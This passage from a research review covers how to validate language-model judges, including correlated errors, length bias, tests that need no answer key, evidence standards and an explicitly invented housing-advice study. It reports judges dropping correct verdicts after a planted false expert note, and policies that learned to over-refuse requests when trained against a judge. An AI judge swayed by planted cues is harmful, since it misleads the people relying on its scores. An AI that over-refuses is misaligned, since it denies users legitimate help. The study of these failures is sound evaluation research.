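The assumption that judges err independently is the larger problem, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. If two judges each err at rate e and their errors have correlation φ, they agree on a share 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ) of items. When they agree on 82% of items, a method that assumes independence would report an accuracy of 90%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, at which the same agreement means an accuracy of 87%. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective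 Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, at which the accuracy would be 82%.

A standard formula converts these correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges. It gives 3.5 for the panel of ten and 2.2 for the panel of nine. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, since the figure can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6 for the panel of nine. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

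Choosing different judges may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, which is a reason to mix developers. But it also reports more similar errors between models that are individually more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors were correlated even between language models and a different kind of judge. Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model carried as much information as one or two independent ratings.

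Without assuming that judges' errors are independent, a team can only estimate a range for their accuracy. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) takes this position because models share training text, benchmarks and methods, so their errors could depend on each other in any way. When two judges disagree about a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong, so judges that disagree on 18% of items must have an average error rate of at least 9%. They could also both be wrong on every item they agree about, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. The 90% estimate that assumes independence is near the top of that range.

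*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies this logic by listing every combination of accuracies consistent with the judges' answers. If no combination has every judge meeting the required standard, at least one judge must fall short. Disagreement can therefore prove that a panel contains a poor judge, but the judges could all be poor and still agree.

### Separating quality from a judge's preferences

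Comparisons between answers have a similar gap. Judges often favour longer answers, so developers sometimes add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula and try to estimate it from the verdicts:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(qA − qB + c(xA − xB)).

Suppose a judge prefers an elaborate answer to a plain one 73% of the time. The elaborate answer could be one point better, or the two could be equally good and the judge could be giving a one-point bonus for elaboration. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that no number of comparisons can distinguish these explanations, because adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from the bonus leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In their data, 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about the split between quality and bonus.

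Software will still return an estimate of c, because it also assumes that quality is unrelated to elaboration. When that is true, the correction can help a lot. In a test with known answers, it helped five inexpensive judges identify a larger share of the five best answers, with gains of 20 to 32 percentage points, but it did not improve the results of the leading models. When better answers tend to be longer, the correction also removes some of their real quality from their scores.

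A small set of trusted labels can show whether the correction helps on a given task. In tests by Xu and colleagues, ten or more labels were enough to avoid applying it by mistake. The alternative is to show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so any preference must come from the judge, and nobody has to rate the answer.

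### Tests that need no answer key

Other faults can be found in the same way, by setting up a case where some verdicts must be wrong whatever the right answer is. The simplest is to show a judge two identical answers, since neither can be better. Usami and colleagues did this with 102 answers, two judges and two prompts, and neither judge ever preferred one copy, so their rate of false preferences is probably below 3%. However, a judge that declared every pair a tie would get the same result. The test also did not reveal how much the prompt affected one of the judges, the older Qwen model, whose success rate on real pairs was 82% with the neutral prompt and 59% with the strict one.

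Swapping the order of two answers catches faults that pairs of identical answers miss. A small Llama judge declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank answers. But on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it always picked a winner, and in 58 of them it chose the same position in both orders. A judge that always picked the longer answer would still pass the swap test, because it would choose the same answer in either order.

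Researchers can test whether irrelevant information sways a judge by adding a misleading cue. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) let four judges use tools to inspect software agents' work, for example by running code or querying a database. After recording each judge's usual verdict, they added a note falsely claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten.

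In most of the Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated and stated the correct conclusion but then gave the verdict in the note, so the tools were not the weak point. Those judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict after longer investigations. A team can count changed verdicts without an answer key, but Brown and colleagues needed automatic checks of the agents' work to tell which changes were harmful.

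All these tests check whether a verdict stays the same when it should, but a judge must also change its verdict when the answer changes in a way that matters. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both with small edits to scientific claims. The judge had to decide whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style. Others widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it more emphatic. Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of those that mattered. They changed their verdicts more often when a claim was widened than when it was made more emphatic.

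People had to decide which edits mattered, because a model might share the judges' blind spots, which would make the test circular. This is easier than full grading, since they only need to say that an edit made a claim less justified, not whether the claim was justified to begin with. Testing judges on such edits can also reveal more than measuring their agreement with existing labels. Chen and colleagues found that a program that used only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge can match many of those votes without assessing the content.

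A judge could pass the tests with both kinds of edit perfectly and still be inaccurate. A judge that answered every yes-or-no question wrongly would keep its verdict after each harmless edit and change it after each edit that reversed the right answer. Also checking the direction of the change would expose this judge, but it would not expose a judge that scores every answer two points too high. To detect that error, someone has to grade some of the answers independently.

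## Standards of evidence where no oracle exists

How much independent grading a team needs depends on what it wants to claim about its judge. The claims below are ordered from easiest to hardest to support, and evidence for one is not enough for the next.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge predicts the oracle | Oracle labels on new problems | Accuracy is below a limit set in advance |
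| The judge matches people on this task | Labels from people working independently of the judge, on a random sample of the task | The judge matches a panel clearly less often than another person does |
| The judge can train a policy in people's place | Independent judgments of what the trained policy writes | People prefer a policy trained on human labels, or find fewer errors in its work |
| The judge works where nobody can check | Tests at increasing difficulty, or outcomes that arrive later | Accuracy falls faster than predicted, or the outcomes contradict the verdicts |

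The team should set a threshold for each claim before it sees any results. Otherwise, it can describe almost any result as good agreement. It should also report a margin of error. If the claim is at least 85% accuracy, a 95% interval of 87–93% supports it, 76–82% refutes it, and 81–89% leaves the question open.

### What each claim requires

To show that a judge predicts the oracle, a team needs separate problems for training, for choosing prompts and checkpoints, and for the final score. New answers to old problems are not enough, since judges of mathematics were less accurate on unseen questions. Oracle labels are easy to produce, so a team can usually collect a thousand or more. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 independent pairs give a margin of error of about 2 points. If the pairs instead come from 100 problems, ten from each, and the judge's results on pairs from the same problem have a correlation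 of 0.3, they carry only as much information as 270 independent pairs. The margin is then nearly 4 points.

The score also needs a baseline. In their work on small edits to scientific claims, Chen and colleagues found that RewardBench's attempt to control for length had introduced a bias toward shorter responses. The shorter response was the correct one in 59.7% of pairs, so a program that always picked it could beat guessing by almost 10 points.

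To claim that a judge matches people, a team needs human labels from the same task and language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers and found that researchers often use judges in languages where the judges lack adequate human validation. The team should decide in advance who the raters are, what question they answer and how to combine their answers. Raters must not see the judge's verdicts, and the team must not score the judge on labels it used to choose the judge's prompt.

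It is useful to compare the judge with a human labeler. Four people label each item, and the team counts how often the judge and the fourth person each match the majority label of the other three. If exactly one of the two matches on 30% of items, the difference between their match rates has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 200 items and about 4 with 800.

A judge that passes this test may still be unsafe to train against, as the policies that learned to refuse requests showed. To support the training claim, the team needs a policy trained on the judge's labels, another trained on human labels, and raters who supplied none of those labels and don't know which policy wrote which response. It should fix the length of training in advance, or choose checkpoints without using these raters. It should also read a random sample of the outputs and have people rate outputs from several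 stages of training, because over-optimization may appear only late.

The margin of error must also reflect differences between training runs. Suppose raters prefer the judge-trained policy 58%, 50% and 42% of the time in three runs, with 200 comparisons each. Treating these as 600 independent comparisons gives a margin of 4 points around the average of 50%. The margin calculated from the variation between the three runs is 20 points.

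Nobody can label tasks that nobody can check, so evidence that a judge is accurate on them has to be indirect. One approach is to use tasks of increasing difficulty whose answers stay hidden from the method. Researchers define difficulty in advance, for instance by how long experts need, and train and tune the judge only on the easiest tasks. They then predict its accuracy on the hardest tasks before looking at their labels.

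Suppose the judge's accuracy at the first three levels is 92%, 90% and 87%. A straight line through these figures predicts about 85% at the fourth. If the judge reaches only 78%, the team has no good basis for extending the line to a fifth level that no one can grade. With 400 problems per level, the margin of error is about 4 points, small enough to tell 78% from 85%. A correct prediction would support the claim but not prove it, since accuracy could still drop sharply at the next level.

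The other approach is to wait for an outcome, such as a court ruling, a repeat of an experiment or a laboratory test like the ones run on Co-Scientist's proposals. The team records the judge's verdicts before anyone knows the outcome. It must follow up both low-rated and high-rated candidates, and report how many never produced an outcome.

### Disclosing where the oracle was used

Readers can check these separations only if the researchers report every use of the oracle, including in versions they abandoned. Each row below is a point where an oracle can influence a study, and an entry of "none" is also informative. The same rows apply to human labels if those served as the standard.

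| Point in the study | What to report | Case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Tasks left out because no program could score them | PPE Correctness contains only pairs with one right and one wrong answer |
| Collection of examples | Whether the oracle shaped the behaviour that the judge labelled | Motif's observations came from agents trained on the game score |
| Training labels | How many came from the oracle, and which models learned from them | J1 learned partly from a mathematics answer key |
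| Choice of judge and prompt | Every candidate and its score | VLM-AR3L compared eight vision-language models on 100 labelled pairs |
| Revision | Every score shown to a researcher or a model | Eureka gave GPT-4 the success scores after each round |
| Stopping point | Which score decided when training stopped | Using the correct answers to stop raised weak-to-strong scores by about 10 points |
| Assumptions about the data | Facts known only from the answers | The weak-to-strong confidence term assumed that half the answers were right |
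| Final score | How many times anyone queried the test labels | Nine AI agents could query the score without limit |

### Existing proposals

Other researchers have proposed rules that partly address this problem. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) describe 14 errors that arise when language models evaluate other systems, including circularity, and give a test and a safeguard for each. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the judge and its evaluation. Teams can use the list of errors to find faults and the cards to record their decisions. Neither sets out how much evidence a larger claim needs.

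The cards cover much of what belongs in the disclosure table, such as which models and prompts the team tried, how each scored, and when the team stopped adjusting them. Chehbouni and colleagues also object that researchers often validate a judge once and then use it on new tasks without checking it again.

However, they recommend using one trial dataset both to improve the judge and to assess its validity, and none of the 45 questions covers whether the final check used fresh labels. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 items, and every prompt is really 75% accurate. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will score about 83% by luck. The cards also set no pass mark. Chehbouni and colleagues say even moderate agreement may be acceptable if it is in line with the state of the art, but the best available judge may still be too poor for the purpose.

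Researchers also have to decide what people should do and what they can leave to the model. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rejects two common arrangements. People who review a model's verdicts tend to approve them even when they are wrong, which is the "rubber-stamp effect" in the list of 14 errors. People who work alone and give one score to a long answer avoid that influence, but the task is tiring and their standards drift.

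In Dietz's prototype, people write the criteria and a model applies them. An expert reads answers from unnamed systems in random order and highlights information that matters, such as a passage about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry. The expert marks each point as one that an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The model rewords each point as a question and checks every answer for it, but may not add points of its own. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* reports that this approach guards effectively against circularity as long as AI did not write the points. The "avoid" category also addresses a weakness of the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, which seldom penalized a false sentence.

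The prototype comes without a user study. The model can still match points to the wrong answers, so a person needs to check its matches. An expert who works from existing answers may overlook something that every system left out. In the last step, experts can adjust the weights after seeing whether the ranking of systems agrees with their own impression. This may improve the criteria, but the resulting agreement cannot count as validation. Validation would require a second group of experts to rank the systems without seeing the scores.

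Human labels also need renewal. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates customer-service agents. Independent human audits estimate the LLM judge's accuracy and renew the reference labels. Luo and Gao recommend measuring that accuracy again whenever the product, its users, the guidelines, the judge's prompt or the underlying model changes. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will show a true improvement of 10 points as one of 6 points. A change in these error rates can also look like a change in the product.

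Luo and Gao also use disagreements between people and judges to correct labels, revise guidelines or improve the judge. This is sensible, but a team that reviewed only the disagreements would bias its labels towards the judge. Suppose people and the judge each mislabel 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, and both mislabel the same 40. They agree on 880 items, including those 40. A reviewer correctly settles the other 120, but the 40 shared errors remain. Measured against the corrected labels, the judge appears to be 94% accurate, although its true accuracy is 90%. To find the shared errors, the team must also review a random sample of the items on which people and the judge agree.

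Dietz, whose paper explained how a judge's validation expires, lists four conditions for trustworthy scores. The judge must be independent of the systems it scores, answer narrow questions rather than give one overall grade, rely on human-made material that a model could not guess, and be audited again by people in every cycle. These conditions overlap with the other proposals, but the third adds a useful test of the human contribution, because criteria that a model could have produced alone provide little protection.

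All these proposals rely on people who can recognize a good answer, so they offer little help with tasks that nobody can check. They also cover training in less detail than evaluation. Chehbouni and colleagues cite the human ratings of policies in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* as an example of how to assess a judge used for training, but their cards do not require such a test.

### Noisy labels, cost and fluent answers

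A team can estimate how much of the disagreement between human labelers is noise by having the same people label some items twice. Suppose advisers repeat their own choice on 90% of pairs, but two advisers agree on only 70%. If noise were the only cause, two advisers would also agree about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore reflects lasting differences of opinion, which more labels from the same people would not remove.

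Clearer rating instructions can reduce the need for extra labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) simulates how well teams choose among judges. Three ratings per item led to much better choices than one. But when the instructions left only one reasonable answer per item, one rating worked as well as three under vague instructions.

Expert labels are expensive, but it takes few of them to refute a bold claim. If a team claims 95% accuracy and experts reject 10 of the first 40 verdicts, the confidence interval for accuracy is about 59–87%, which rules out the claim. To support the claim with an observed accuracy of 97%, the team needs about 280 labels for the whole interval to lie above 95%. A team that cannot afford that many can make a narrower claim.

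Fluent writing can also mislead people, so a preference for one answer is weak evidence that it is correct. A team can plant errors in some answers to measure how well its raters check the content. If raters catch only 12 of 40 planted errors, their preferences may be a fair measure of style but not of accuracy.

Agreement among raters is not enough to show that their labels are correct. Luo and Gao point out that agreement can fall while the labels improve, for example when raters who had passed nearly everything start to notice more faults. They had to revise their own human reference labels. This is a reason to audit human labels as well as the judge, but it does not justify trusting a judge that nobody has audited.

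### Validation without a settled target

Some things, such as the quality of advice, have no measure accurate enough to serve as the right answer. Psychologists have long faced this problem with traits such as anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed *construct validity* for assessing tests of such traits. Researchers state what should follow if a test measures the trait, then check those predictions. One confirmed prediction is weak evidence because something else may explain it, but a varied series of them is harder to explain any other way.

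Researchers testing a judge that scores advice might predict that the score will stay the same if they change only the layout, and fall if they delete a vital deadline. They might also predict that experienced advisers' answers will score higher than trainees' answers, and that people who receive high-scoring advice will return less often with the same problem. If a prediction fails, either the judge is poor or the researchers have misunderstood what makes advice good.

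*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) finds that research on judges has focused more on reliability, such as whether a judge repeats its verdict, than on validity. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's consistency under harmless edits does not limit how it responds to edits that matter.

In one study, researchers compared judges at the same level of consistency, because a judge that changes its verdict after every edit would otherwise look very sensitive. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set the cut-off. They also used different families of models to write, check and judge the edits, and decided in advance how closely the people classifying the edits had to agree.

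Labels are also hard to interpret when one person considers several answers reasonable. Suppose ten people must label a comment as toxic or not toxic, and four choose "toxic". The other six might firmly reject that label, or they might think either label is reasonable and choose "not toxic" only because they had to pick one. The recorded votes are the same in both cases. But if raters could select every label they considered reasonable, "toxic" would get four votes in the first case and ten in the second.

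*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls this *rating indeterminacy* and shows that it can change which judge is best. Using existing labels of online comments, the researchers varied the assumed chance that someone who had not chosen "toxic" would still consider that label reasonable. They compared each judge's decisions to allow or remove comments with the decisions that people's full answers would imply. When the chance was zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 61% of the decisions and Mistral Small 6%. When it was 40%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 42% and Mistral Small 100%.

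Researchers cannot tell from forced choices which situation is real, so they have to ask raters for every answer the raters consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, choosing a judge by forced-choice labels gave results up to 31% worse than choosing one by these fuller answers.

When no oracle exists, validating a judge means checking it against a more precise target. If several answers are acceptable, the judge should choose one of them. If groups have lasting differences in taste, the judge can predict what share of a named group prefers each answer, and it fails if it predicts 90% when the true share is 55%. If researchers cannot name any result that would count against the judge, they have no claim to validate. *LLJ Cards* includes the question of whether a team should evaluate the concept at all.

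### An invented study of housing advice

Suppose a housing charity wants a language model to answer tenants' questions and a judge to supply the training labels. A program can check whether an answer gives the right notice period, so the charity's researchers have an oracle for 6,000 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They use 4,000 to train the judge and 1,000 to choose among eight versions of it. On the last 1,000, which they use only once, the judge picks the right answer 93% of the time (interval 91.4–94.6%). The whole interval is above their minimum of 90%, so the judge predicts the program's verdicts. Their disclosure table lists the 4,000 training labels, all eight versions with their scores, and the fact that the final 1,000 questions were used once.

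The program cannot tell whether an answer is clear or suits the tenant's situation. The researchers therefore draw 800 real enquiries at random, each with two answers. Four advisers choose the better answer without seeing the judge's verdict. The fourth adviser agrees with the majority of the other three on 592 enquiries (74%), and the judge agrees with that majority on 584 (73%). Exactly one of the two agrees with it on 200 enquiries, so the margin of error runs from the judge being 4.5 points behind the adviser to 2.5 points ahead. The researchers had decided to accept a gap of up to 5 points, so the result supports the claim for enquiries as a whole.

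They had also planned to report evictions separately, because mistakes there do the most harm. On 160 eviction cases, the fourth adviser matches the majority 120 times (75%) and the judge matches it 104 times (65%). The interval for the difference puts the judge 2 to 18 points behind. This range includes values on both sides of the 5-point limit, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim for evictions, and the researchers leave them out of it.

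Next, they train five policies on the judge's labels and five on advisers' labels, stopping every run at a point fixed in advance. Advisers who took no part in the earlier stages compare the two kinds of policy on 1,000 new enquiries, 200 for each pair of runs. They prefer the judge-trained policy in 47%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 53% of comparisons. The average is 50%, with an interval of about 47–53% that allows for differences between runs. The whole interval is above the researchers' limit of 45%, so the judge passes.

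The researchers had chosen two outcomes, preference and serious legal errors. Solicitors check the law in both answers to 600 of the new enquiries, without knowing which policy wrote them. They find serious errors in 60 answers from the judge-trained policies and 30 from the others, a difference of 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3. The researchers had decided to accept at most one extra error per 100 answers, so the claim that the judge can train a policy in people's place fails, even though the advisers had no overall preference. With only 100 enquiries, the margin of error would have been about 7 points and the result inconclusive.

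At five minutes per comparison and ten per legal check, this work takes about 350 hours of advisers' time and 200 hours of solicitors' time. The researchers could have saved most of the advisers' time by starting with the training test, because the legal errors alone ruled out the planned use.

They also want to know whether the judge can assess disputes on which specialists disagree. They collect 300 pending tribunal cases, each with two analyses that predict opposite rulings, and record which analysis the judge prefers. Over the next year, tribunals decide 120 of the cases, and the judge preferred the correct prediction in 66 of them (55%). The interval is 46–64%, below the limit of 65%, so this claim fails too. The other 180 cases settled or remain open, so even a good result would have applied only to disputes that reach a ruling.

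The researchers can now retrain the judge on the solicitors' corrections. They will then need new enquiries to test it, because it will have been trained on corrections to these 600.
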